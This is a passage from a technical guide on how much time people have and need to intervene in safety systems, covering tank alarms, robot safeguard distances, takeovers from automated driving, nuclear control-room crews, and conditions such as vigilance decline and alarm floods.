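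| Alarm level | Alarm to overflow | Operator's half | Long enough for work in the plant? | Long enough for work in the control room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 min | 20 min | Yes | Yes |
| 85% | 30 min | 15 min | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 20 min | 10 min | No | Yes |
| 95% | 10 min | 5 min | No | No |

Applying the rule to the IEC figure instead would give half of 80 minutes, or 40 minutes, which is longer than the whole interval from the alarm at 85 percent to the overflow.

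These thresholds are a consultant's rules of thumb, and a plant with a distant valve may need more time. But an alarm can also be set too low. If ordinary fillings end at 83 percent, an alarm at 80 percent will sound during every one, and operators will learn to ignore it.

Bridges's requirement that the operator be out of harm's way can make the deadline earlier. Suppose the valve is beside the tank and a worker needs 3 minutes to get clear. The worker has to leave by the 27th minute, although closing the valve at the 28th would still prevent the overflow. If the worker stayed until the 28th minute and the valve jammed, there would be too little time to get clear before the tank overflowed.

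### A person walking towards a robot

Near a robot, the harm comes when a person reaches the moving parts, so the time available depends on distance. ISO sets out the calculation in ISO 13855, which it revised in 2024. Designers use it to position devices such as light curtains and laser scanners, which stop a machine when someone approaches. The basic formula is

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

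- *S* is the separation distance, the minimum distance between the point where a person triggers the device and the hazard zone.
- *K* is the speed of approach. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, it is 2,000 millimetres per second for a hand or arm and 1,600 for walking. Designers may use the walking speed if the higher one gives a distance above 500 millimetres, but the result must then be at least 500.
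- *T* is the overall response time, from the triggering of the device until the machine no longer poses the danger. It includes the delay in the control system, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. Designers who measure it use the longest of ten measurements.
- *D*<sub>DS</sub> is the reaching distance, which is how far part of the body can get past the device before triggering it.
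- *Z* covers further allowances, such as errors in measuring the person's position.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, works through the case of a robot watched by a camera system overhead. It assumes walking speed, a response time of 0.3 seconds and a position error of 50 millimetres. The system reliably detects objects 55 millimetres across, and the designer adds those 55 millimetres as well, because an object may have to be fully inside the zone before the system registers it. At this resolution, a forearm and hand can reach 388 millimetres into the zone undetected. The separation distance is

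*S* = (1,600 × 0.3) + 388 + 50 + 55 = 973 millimetres

With a coarser system that detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more, an outstretched arm could go unnoticed. The reaching distance rises to 850 millimetres and *S* to 1,450 millimetres. Making the resolution 15 millimetres coarser therefore requires almost half a metre more floor, because the system detects the person later in their approach. The reaching distance is longer still for a scanner that scans across the floor and detects only legs. Leuze's *Parallel approach* puts it at 1,200 millimetres, since a person can lean that far over the scanned area.

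The same reasoning gives a deadline when a colleague has to stop the robot by hand. Suppose the colleague is meant to act when a person steps over a line 4 metres from the hazard zone. The person's outstretched arm shortens the distance to 3.15 metres, which takes 2 seconds at walking speed. If the robot needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the colleague has about 1.7 seconds to notice, decide and press the button. Each extra second would require moving the line back another 1.6 metres.

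If the machine also moves, it closes part of the gap, and the 2024 edition adds a term for this. For example, a mobile robot might travel at 1 metre per second for 0.1 seconds before its brakes act, then take half a second to stop. It would cover 35 centimetres in those 0.6 seconds, while a person walking towards it would cover 96. A designer who treated the robot as stationary would place the detection boundary 35 centimetres too close.

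In a DGUV test of walking speed, 20 people did assembly work beside a virtual robot, and the results supported the figure of 1,600 millimetres per second. But ISO excludes running, jumping and falling, so a distance that protects someone walking may not protect someone who trips. The formula also doesn't cover people who avoid triggering the device, because it counts time from the moment of detection. In another DGUV test, 41 of 43 school pupils managed to crawl under a detection zone that began 300 millimetres above the floor, but only one succeeded when the gap was 200 millimetres.

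### When a car asks its driver to take over

Automated lane keeping steers, accelerates and brakes a car for long periods without commands from the driver. When the system can no longer continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) requires the system to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before it starts to stop the car. When it issues the demand, the car must also switch off any built-in display that the driver is using for something other than driving.

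The driver is not guaranteed 10 seconds in every emergency. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself. The regulation therefore doesn't rely on the driver in the most urgent cases. Even when drivers do get 10 seconds, some may need longer to take over safely, depending on how quickly they regain their awareness of the traffic.

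The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records an amendment, in force since 4 January 2023, that raised the limit to 130 km/h. A car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one. If the driver does not respond and the car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs a further 35 metres to stop from the old limit or 163 metres from the new one. For a planned event, such as the end of the road on which the system can operate, the regulation requires a demand early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, that means more than half a kilometre in advance. A map can provide that much warning, but a sensor may not detect a lost load on the road from that far away.

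Drivers using driver assistance have no guaranteed 10 seconds. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road. The first cue may be the obstacle itself, which could leave as little as the 1.9 seconds in the braking example. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and warn one who is not, but because this warning is triggered by the driver's behaviour, it may come well before a hazard appears or after T3 has passed.

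### When the time available is uncertain

In the examples so far, filling rates, braking and walking speeds were treated as known. In a real fire, the deadline depends on the growth of the flames, the airflow, the sensitivity of the detectors and the distance to vital equipment. The NRC accepts two ways of accounting for these factors.

A conservative calculation makes assumptions that shorten the time available. For example, the assessor may assume that a fire disables everything in a room immediately but that the detectors respond late. If people could act in time even under these assumptions, the assessor does not need to model the fire in detail. A best-estimate calculation is meant to predict what would happen, such as when the heat would reach a particular cable, and must still allow for uncertainty.

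An action may still be feasible even if a conservative calculation shows too little time for it. The NRC allows a plant to show that there would be enough time under more realistic assumptions, with new calculations where the effect of the original assumptions is hard to judge. Reviewers should look closely at such arguments, because people seldom question pessimistic assumptions until they dislike the result.

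Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009) show in *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3* how a best-estimate calculation can locate T3. They simulated accidents at the Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia, delaying the operators' action a little more in each run until the reactor core overheated. In one accident, the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lost their normal water supply, and operators had to start a backup pump. Starting it after 60 minutes kept the core within its temperature limits, but starting it after 70 did not. The true deadline was between the two, and the researchers used 60 minutes.

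Their simulations also showed that, with a leak 2.5 centimetres across and the high-pressure emergency cooling out of service, the core overheated even when the backup pump started without delay. Operators also had to open a relief valve fully by hand. If they did both, they had 100 minutes. Anyone who calculates T3 assumes that the action prevents the harm, and in a complicated system they need to check that assumption separately.

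Best estimates of the time available have errors too. In a third accident, operators had 20 minutes to start the emergency cooling by hand. Prošek and colleagues estimated that an error in the predicted temperature could shorten this time by 3 minutes, and that the timing of the peak was uncertain by about 2 minutes. Even if both errors reduced the time available, operators would have about 15 minutes for an action that takes them 2 minutes. Prošek and colleagues conclude that a detailed uncertainty analysis is worthwhile only when the action matters greatly to the overall risk and there is little time to spare.

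The assessor must also choose when to assume the fault happens. A fire can close a valve or stop a pump at any point, and the NRC tells assessors to choose the moment that leaves the least time. This is often the earliest moment. Losing the water supply to the steam generators, for instance, is generally worse at the start of an accident than after they have been removing heat for a while. But when a diesel generator loses its cooling water, a later fault leaves less time. A diesel generator already running under load could fail within 3 minutes, whereas one that isn't needed yet can stay off until the water returns.

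A larger fault can leave operators more time than a smaller one. In the Krško simulations without automatic emergency cooling, the core overheated soonest after the largest break. But a break of about 5 centimetres left more time than one of about 2, because it lowered the pressure enough for stored cooling water to flow in. Simulating only the largest and smallest breaks would not have shown which sizes left the most time.

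Averaging the time available hides differences between scenarios. Suppose a tank is filled equally often by a small pump, at 0.25 percent of capacity per minute, and a large one, at 1 percent. After an alarm at 85 percent full, the tank overflows in 60 minutes with the small pump and 15 with the large one, an average of 37.5. An operator who needs 20 minutes to respond will be too late whenever the large pump is running, even though 20 minutes is well below the average.

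## Estimating the time a person needs

An assessor has to estimate the time required (T0 to T2), such as the 20 minutes the operator needs in the last example. Anyone who guesses it as a single number can easily think only of operating the valve and forget the minutes before that. Breaking the response into parts makes such omissions easier to notice.

### The parts of a response

- Detecting: the person notices the cue.
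- Diagnosing: they work out what is wrong.
- Deciding: they choose what to do, often with a colleague or a written procedure.
- Moving: they reach for the control or travel to it.
- Operating: they press, turn or steer.
- Confirming: they check that the action has had its effect.

Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues (1984), in *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, built a similar computer model of nuclear operators and added a phase for recovering from errors. An operator who turns the wrong switch needs time to notice, undo the mistake and try again.

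The parts don't always come in this order. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) cites interviews with licensed operators, which showed that operators often act on symptoms before they have a full diagnosis and use the plant's reaction to help them find one. They also memorise some immediate actions and carry them out before opening the procedure. Parts can also overlap, as when a driver reaches for the wheel while still searching the road, so adding up their times overestimates the total.

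Which part takes longest depends on the setting. In a car, the controls are within arm's length, and the driver spends most of the time looking up, letting go of whatever they are holding and understanding the traffic. In a cockpit, pressing the autopilot disconnect button takes a moment, but the pilot may need much longer to realise what the automation is doing. Diagnosis usually takes longest in a control room as well, because the operator has to find the one fault that explains several readings. In the plant, preparation and travel often take longest. A worker may need ten minutes to reach a valve and one minute to close it.

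### Two laws for the quickest parts

Psychologists have good formulas for two small pieces of the response. The Hick-Hyman law gives the average time to choose between *n* equally likely signals, each with its own response:

choice time = *a* + *b* × log<sub>2</sub> *n*

The constants *a* and *b* come from experiments. Each doubling of the number of options adds *b* to the time needed to choose. With illustrative values of 0.2 seconds for *a* and 0.15 seconds for *b*, choosing between two buttons takes 0.35 seconds and choosing among eight takes 0.65 seconds.

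Fitts's law gives the time to move a hand to a target of width *W* at a distance *D*:

movement time = *c* + *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(2*D* ÷ *W*)

If *c* and *d* are both 0.1 seconds, reaching a button 4 centimetres wide from 40 centimetres away takes 0.1 + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub> 20, or about 0.53 seconds. Doubling the button's width shortens this by 0.1 seconds.

Choosing among eight buttons and reaching the right one takes about 1.2 seconds in total, a small fraction of most real response times. When Beare and colleagues tested control-room crews, the median time to the first action was 10 seconds after a feedwater pump tripped and 185 seconds after a condenser began to lose its vacuum. Those 1.2 seconds would make up about an eighth of the shorter time and less than a hundredth of the longer one.

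The laws leave out so much because they come from experiments in which the participant sits ready, knows every possible signal and has already learned the response to each. The participant doesn't have to diagnose a problem, consult anyone or walk anywhere. The formulas are useful for comparing two panel layouts, or for a machine whose operator is already watching and has only a second or two to respond. They are unsuitable for estimating how long a whole response takes.

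### How long drivers take

Researchers have timed drivers taking over from automation more often than almost any other operators. The largest summary is a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants and defined takeover time as the interval from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's intervention by braking, steering or pressing a button. The average times for 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45.

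That standard deviation measures how much the averages differ between conditions, and is a poor guide to how much individual drivers differ. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times could have been much longer than the means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers. In one experiment they list, the median was 3.5 seconds, but times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times more variable.

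Comparisons within the same study show what changes the average takeover time. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the next time, but a real driver may not have had a request for months. In a few studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a request by sound or vibration than to one that appeared only on a display. A meta-analysis of 19 studies, *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), also found that vibration generally worked better than a visual signal, particularly when the driver's eyes were busy, and that combining signals could help further. Age had no consistent effect in the 2019 analysis.

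Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compared the mean of 2.72 seconds with records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, which average 1.14 seconds. The drivers in such records are usually employees whose job is to watch the car. If these drivers were too, the gap reflects their readiness as well as the difference between a road and a simulator. But *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate on-road experiment that also found faster responses than in simulators, and others in which people's responses became faster over several rides.

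In one study, eight professional driving assessors rode through real traffic jams in a car that seemed automated but had a hidden human driver. They were free to look away but generally kept watching the traffic. People on a short ride with a new system may therefore be more alert than they would be after a year of commuting with it.

On a real track, too, takeover time depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, used a similar car with members of the public, who played Tetris, watched a documentary or read and summarised a text for about 15 minutes before each request. They took longer to take over after the documentary and the text than after Tetris, a difference that would be hidden if all three tasks were classed as "looking at a screen". Shi and Bengler attribute it to how closely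 each task resembles driving and how early it lets the mind switch tasks.

### Hands on the wheel and control of the car

Takeover times are hard to compare because researchers stop timing at different moments. Some stop when the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses a button to switch off the automation. Others stop at the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. A few wait until the car's motion is stable again.

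The time a driver takes to get physically ready is a poor measure of the time they need to regain control. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which this time hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know that a lorry is alongside. Even a deliberate steering movement shows only that the driver has begun to act. According to on-road research cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, drivers' visual attention to the road ahead can take at least 15 seconds to return to its level in normal manual driving.

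The first input therefore often comes before T2 on the timeline. A driver who has to change lanes must still check the mirror, steer across and straighten up. Liang and colleagues call the extra time a designer allows beyond the takeover time the "takeover buffer". From experiments with a recommended total time, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. A later simulator experiment, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), found that safety and comfort were best with buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds.

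The average driver would then need about 8 or 9 seconds, which is within the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows before the car starts to stop. But a driver who took 6.7 seconds to make the first input, like the slowest in the experiment above, would need nearly 12 seconds even with a 5-second buffer. In *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) conclude that 10 seconds is often enough after an undemanding task, but that complex situations or deep distraction may require more. They found no universally accepted threshold for a safe takeover.

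### The time allowed shapes the time taken

People take control more slowly when they have more time. In the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, a larger time budget added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover time, and the longest average in the collection, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Liang and colleagues list a 2024 experiment in which drivers took an average of 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds, 2.98 when they had 7, 3.47 when they had 11, and 3.08 when they had 15.

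The time a person needs therefore depends partly on the deadline. Drivers who respond in 2 seconds under a tight deadline may be braking or steering too hard. Those who take 20 seconds of a one-minute countdown may be able to respond sooner but are finishing a paragraph they were reading. An assessor should use times measured under roughly the deadline that the real system will set, and check how well people drove as well as how soon they responded. If the times were measured under a different deadline, subtracting them from the time available may give a margin that doesn't exist.

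More time doesn't always make a takeover more likely to succeed. Gaspar, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control*, studied routine takeovers in a high-fidelity simulator, with windows of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 15 seconds. At every window length except 15 seconds, some drivers failed to resume control. The success rate was lowest at 4 seconds, but it was also lower at 10 than at 6 or 8. Drivers who succeeded tended to look up and put a hand on the wheel early, and even with a long window they had to begin within a few seconds. A designer could therefore make the takeover request more insistent if the driver hasn't looked up after, say, three seconds.

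### Control-room crews in a simulator

Beare and colleagues wanted to test a draft American standard, ANSI-N660, which set the minimum time designers had to allow before relying on an operator to act. The minimum was 5 minutes for moderately frequent events, 10 for infrequent ones and 20 for the rarest and most severe, because a severe, unfamiliar accident was expected to put operators under more stress and be harder to recognise.

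Twenty-four groups from three electricity companies went through ten simulated faults during refresher training. Each group had four or five people, nearly all of them licensed operators, who did not know which fault was coming. A program recorded every switch they operated, and the researchers measured the time from the first cue to the first significant action. The table shows seven of the ten faults. The 95th percentile, estimated from a curve fitted to the results, is the time within which 95 percent of groups would be expected to act.

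| Fault | Median (s) | 95th percentile (s) | Draft interval (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged fuel | 7 | 22 | 1,200 |
| Feedwater pump trip | 10 | 55 | 300 |
| Loss of outside power | 12 | 55 | 600 |
| Condenser tube leak | 75 | 322 | 300 |
| Relief valve stuck open | 89 | 350 | 600 |
| Radioactivity in cooling water | 112 | 297 | 300 |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 185 | 387 | 300 |

Most responses fell within the draft intervals, but severity did not predict how long they took. The most serious fault had the fastest response, and the two that exceeded their intervals were in the mildest class. The clarity of the cue and the amount of checking explain the response times better. Damaged fuel set off an unmistakable alarm that called for a simple action. For the tube leak, operators had to compare instruments to find which of four condensers was affected, and for the relief valve, someone had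 to leave the main panel to read a recorder behind it. Loss of vacuum first showed as a slight fall in the generator's output. The researchers timed responses from that fall because all but one of the groups acted before the alarm.

The study included only three faults in the two more severe classes, too few to settle whether the longer intervals were needed. It also could not test the effect of real fear. Its results still give good reason to doubt any estimate that is based on an accident's severity and ignores what the operator will see.

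The spread matters as much as the medians, because the 95th percentile was between two and eight times the median, depending on the fault. Crews that were quick on one exercise were only slightly more likely to be quick on the next, so a plant could not avoid slow responses by picking its fastest crew. These times end at the first action, so they are closer to T1 than to T2.

### Operating from a distance

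A remote operator faces the same delays as someone on the spot, plus other delays, including the time video and commands take to travel. Suppose a delivery vehicle moves at 5 metres per second, its video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator's screen, and a stop command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the brakes (the figures are invented). When an obstacle appears on the screen, the vehicle is 1.5 metres closer to it than the video shows. After the operator sends the stop command, the vehicle travels another metre before the command reaches the brakes.

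The video delay makes T0 later and the command delay makes T3 earlier, so both reduce the time available. An assessor can instead start timing when the camera captures the obstacle and add both delays to the time required. The margin is the same as long as the assessor counts each delay once. The calculation should use the longest delay the link can plausibly produce, since an average understates the delay when the network is congested. A frozen picture is worse than a late one because the operator can't tell them apart when the road is empty. A running clock in the corner of the image shows whether the picture has frozen.

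If the operator has to see the result of each movement before making the next, every correction adds another round-trip delay. At 0.5 seconds per round trip, four corrections over this link would add 2 seconds to the time the work itself takes.

The camera may also show only a narrow slice of the scene, with little sense of depth, and the operator can't feel the vehicle brake or hear a horn from the side. An operator who was busy with another vehicle must first learn which one needs help, where it is, what it was trying to do and what surrounds it. Drivers sitting in the car can need 15 seconds or more before they look at the road normally again, and a remote operator starts with less information. This vehicle would travel 75 metres in 15 seconds. A remote operator can press a stop button much sooner than that, but steering safely around something requires an understanding of the scene that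 they may not yet have.

### A time budget for one action

A condenser turns steam back into water by passing it over tubes of cooling water, and a leaking tube can let salts into the water that returns to the reactor. Suppose an operator must find the leaking condenser, then close two valves and stop a pump. The assessor writes down a typical and a slow time for each step. The times in the table are invented, except that the slow time for operating the controls is based on the draft standard's minimum of 45 seconds per manipulation, which includes checking that it has taken effect.

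| Step | Typical (s) | Slow (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: notice the alarm and read its label | 10 | 25 |
| Diagnose: compare readings from four condensers | 40 | 80 |
| Decide: consult the supervisor and the procedure | 10 | 45 |
| Move: walk to the panel | 5 | 10 |
| *Time to first action* | *65* | *160* |
| Operate: three controls, each checked on its lamp | 45 | 135 |
| Confirm: see that the salt reading has stopped rising | 60 | 120 |
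| **Time required** | **170** | **415** |

The typical subtotal of 65 seconds is close to the median of 75 measured in the simulator, but the slow subtotal of 160 seconds is only about half the measured 95th percentile of 322. Something is missing from the slow column, perhaps a second round of readings when the first is ambiguous, or the delay when an operator is still dealing with another alarm. Until the assessor knows what it is, the measured figure should replace the estimate. The slow total then becomes 322 + 135 + 120 = 577 seconds, or nearly ten minutes, compared with less than three in the typical column.

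Adding up the slow times for each step can overestimate the total, because few people are slow at every step. But a confusing alarm or fatigue can slow every step, so the assessor shouldn't assume that time lost in one step will be made up in the next.

The budget needs its last line even though the valves are already closed by then, because the salt reading is the first sign that the operator has isolated the wrong condenser. Going through the readings again and operating three more controls would take another 80 + 135 = 215 seconds at the slow pace, plus the time to reopen the valves that should have stayed open. If the time available doesn't cover this, the operator has only one attempt.

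### Where the figures come from

A timed walk-through in the plant includes the actual distances, doors and labels, but it tends to give times that are too short, partly because participants know what is coming. Asking people to respond to an unannounced cue removes some of this bias.

Simulators can repeat the same dangerous fault dozens of times, but people in a simulator expect trouble. In one exercise, eight of Beare's groups reacted before the alarm sounded, which the researchers attributed to this alertness. The groups were also larger than the usual reactor crew of two or three, and the study recorded whoever acted first. If each member of a group of four has an even chance of being faster than average, the chance that at least one is faster is 1 − (½)<sup>4</sup>, or about 94 percent. These biases make the measured times too short, whereas the driving research suggests that simulator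 times can be too long, so an assessor can't correct simulator times with one standard factor. The Oak Ridge programme behind the reactor studies planned to compare its simulator times with records of similar events at working plants.

Records of real events include responses made in surprise and fear, but serious events are rare. A log may also show when someone threw a switch but not when they could first have known they should. If the log begins with the operator's first reaction, it leaves out the time they took to notice the problem.

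Sometimes an assessor has only expert judgement to rely on, especially for a system that nobody has built yet. Kozinsky and colleagues complained that most figures for nuclear operators came from experts' opinions or from studies of other jobs. Such judgements can be wrong. The intervals in the draft standard came from a plausible theory about severity, but the crews' times did not follow them. The 45 seconds for each manipulation in the worked budget is also a judgement, and none of the ten exercises tested it. Experts are likely to give better estimates if the assessor asks them about one step at a time, shows them the display the operator will see, and asks how long a slow colleague would take on a bad night.

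## Conditions that slow people down or keep them from acting

Some people never act, even when the control works, they can reach it, and the estimate gives them enough time. An assessor has to treat inaction separately from slowness, because even an estimate based on a slow operator in poor conditions assumes that the operator eventually acts. A condition that slows people down lengthens the time they need, and an earlier cue can make up for it. But if one operator in ten never responds to an alarm, the override fails at least one time in ten, however much time operators have.

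Most of the conditions in this section can have either effect.

| Condition | How it lengthens the time required | How it can lead to no response |
|---|---|---|
| Long, uneventful monitoring | The person notices the cue later | A brief cue ends before the person notices it |
| Being out of the loop | The person must first work out what the automation has been doing | The display looks normal, so the person never investigates |
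| Surprise and startle | The person needs time to recover and make sense of the event | The person freezes, or does the wrong thing and doesn't correct it |
| Too many alarms | The important alarm waits behind others | The operator silences it unread |
| Too much trust | The person checks less often | The person sees the hazard and expects the automation to deal with it |
| Reluctance | The person hesitates or asks a supervisor | The person decides to leave the system alone |

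### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

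Mackworth studied monitoring in the laboratory. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a clock face in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring by tank crews and others, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more gradually after that. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

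People also respond more slowly to the signals they do notice, according to several early experiments reported in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). Whether a lapse of attention causes a delay or a miss depends partly on how long the signal lasts. A double step of the pointer is over in an instant, so anyone who looks away at that moment misses it. If a warning lamp stays lit until someone acknowledges it, a person who looked away can still notice it later.

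Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or less willing to report a signal they are unsure of. They may also stop looking for a while, though Klein and Feltmate note that this is hard to distinguish in the data from the other two combined. The remedy depends on the cause, because a brighter lamp doesn't help someone who is looking elsewhere, but a sound might. People generally monitor sounds more reliably than displays, and they do better still when they see and hear a signal at the same time.

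The evidence for shorter watches is good. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline in performance, and so did telling participants how well they were doing. Urging them to pay close attention had no effect. In another experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced missed signals and the slowing of responses. Changing the rota is therefore a better first step than posting reminders to stay alert.

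People also detect more signals when signals are frequent, and those who train with frequent signals keep detecting more of them after they become rare. This supports adding test signals to jobs where real ones are rare, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans.

The half-hour figure doesn't apply to every monitoring job. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that people reading screening mammograms mostly improved as a session went on. They could look at each image for as long as they needed, and any tumour stayed in the image while they looked. A study of 22 baggage screeners who also set their own pace found only limited evidence of a decline. A guard watching a bank of screens for a brief movement has a job much closer to Mackworth's clock.

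### Out of the loop

A person can be alert and still not know what the automation is doing. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with an expert system, whose role ranged from giving advice to full automation. When the system failed and they had to decide alone, those who had worked with full automation took longer than those who had worked by hand. They had taken in the basic facts about as well, but understood less of what the facts meant for the journey. Participants who had shared in the decisions lost less of this understanding.

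Endsley and Kiris attribute the difference mainly to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. They used a simple laboratory task, so the times they measured don't transfer to a cockpit or control room. The result does indicate that the delay arises during diagnosis, between T0 and T1. A camera can confirm that the operator is looking at the screen, but it cannot detect this loss of understanding.

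Automation can also remove information that people used without thinking. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* describes paper mills that moved operators from the factory floor to control rooms, where they could no longer hear, smell or feel the machines. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the navigation system lost its satellite signal and began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading. For more than 24 hours, the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on course while it drifted miles away. They had plenty of time to correct the course but never worked out what was wrong. They disregarded lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, and the ship ran aground.

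In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes such failures more likely because designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including the hardest ones. The operator then has to step in when conditions are unusual, after months of little practice. Bainbridge added that if a computer is used because it makes better decisions than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called the monitor's job "an impossible task" in a passage that the EDPS quotes.

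Lee and Seppelt give the example of a flight management system, which reduces pilots' work in level flight, when they have little to do anyway. It adds to their work before landing, when they are busiest, because they also have to program it.

The usual countermeasure is regular practice in manual control, and some pilots switch off the autopilot for this reason. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, if rusty. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising failed instruments. Practising only hand-flying would therefore leave out many of the skills that fade.

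### Surprise and startle

Startle is the body's reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise is the reaction to an event, even a silent one, that doesn't fit what a person expects. Either can interrupt what a person is doing, and a surprised person must also find a new explanation for what they see.

*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) describes a simulator study in which 18 airline pilots faced emergencies, including an aerodynamic stall and an engine failure during take-off. When the emergencies occurred as they do in routine training, the pilots responded promptly and in much the same way. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots responded more slowly and their responses varied more. A rehearsed drill can therefore underestimate both the average response time and how much response times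 vary.

Surprise can also make people do the wrong thing. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, had 20 pilots practise recovering from a stall, then tested them once with warning and once without. Without warning, the pilots had more difficulty following the recovery procedure they had just practised. An assessor therefore can't account for surprise just by adding a few seconds to the time required, but must also allow time for a wrong action and, if correction is possible, for correcting it.

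Varied training helps, though it remains unclear how long the benefit lasts. In a later simulator experiment, Landman and colleagues (2018) gave one group of pilots faults in an unpredictable order and with changing details, and gave another group a more predictable programme. The first group did better when a new problem surprised them. Practising one familiar emergency every six months is probably a poor substitute for varied training.

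### Too many alarms

In 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed hours of disturbance in the plant. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read, diagnose and act on them.

Three guides now set limits for the number of alarms one operator should receive. EEMUA 191 comes from an association of equipment users based in Britain, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation in the United States, and IEC 62682 from the international electrical standards body.

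| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, on average | Under 1 in 10 minutes is very likely acceptable; over 1 a minute is very likely unacceptable | About 1 in 10 minutes is acceptable; about 2 is the most an operator can manage |
| Disturbances | Under 10 in the first 10 minutes should be manageable; over 100 is excessive | Over 10 in 10 minutes is a flood; floods should occupy less than about 1 percent of the time |

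In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do about it. Ten alarms in ten minutes take 200 seconds, a third of the operator's time. Sixty alarms in the same period take 20 minutes, so after ten minutes the operator is ten minutes behind. If the important alarm arrives last and the operator takes them in order, its diagnosis starts almost ten minutes late. In practice, operators rarely take alarms in order. They silence the horn and pick out a few that look serious, so they may never read the important one.

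The limits come more from experience in plants than from controlled experiments. They also count all alarms equally, even though five that each require a search through the plant could overwhelm an operator more than fifteen simple ones.

False and trivial alarms slow people even when they don't arrive all at once. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work. On the ordinary ward, 99 percent of the clinical alarms needed no action. The more such alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next. The study did not assign alarms at random, so busy periods may explain some of the delay.

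Hospitals have shown that large reductions in alarms are possible. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (2014), by Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, describes a heart ward in Boston that changed its alarm limits and silenced alerts that didn't call for action. Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, without any reported harm to patients. However, one ward over a few weeks is too little to rule out a rare missed emergency. Before a plant removes an alarm, someone should check whether it is the cue for a credited action.

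### Trust in automation that is usually right

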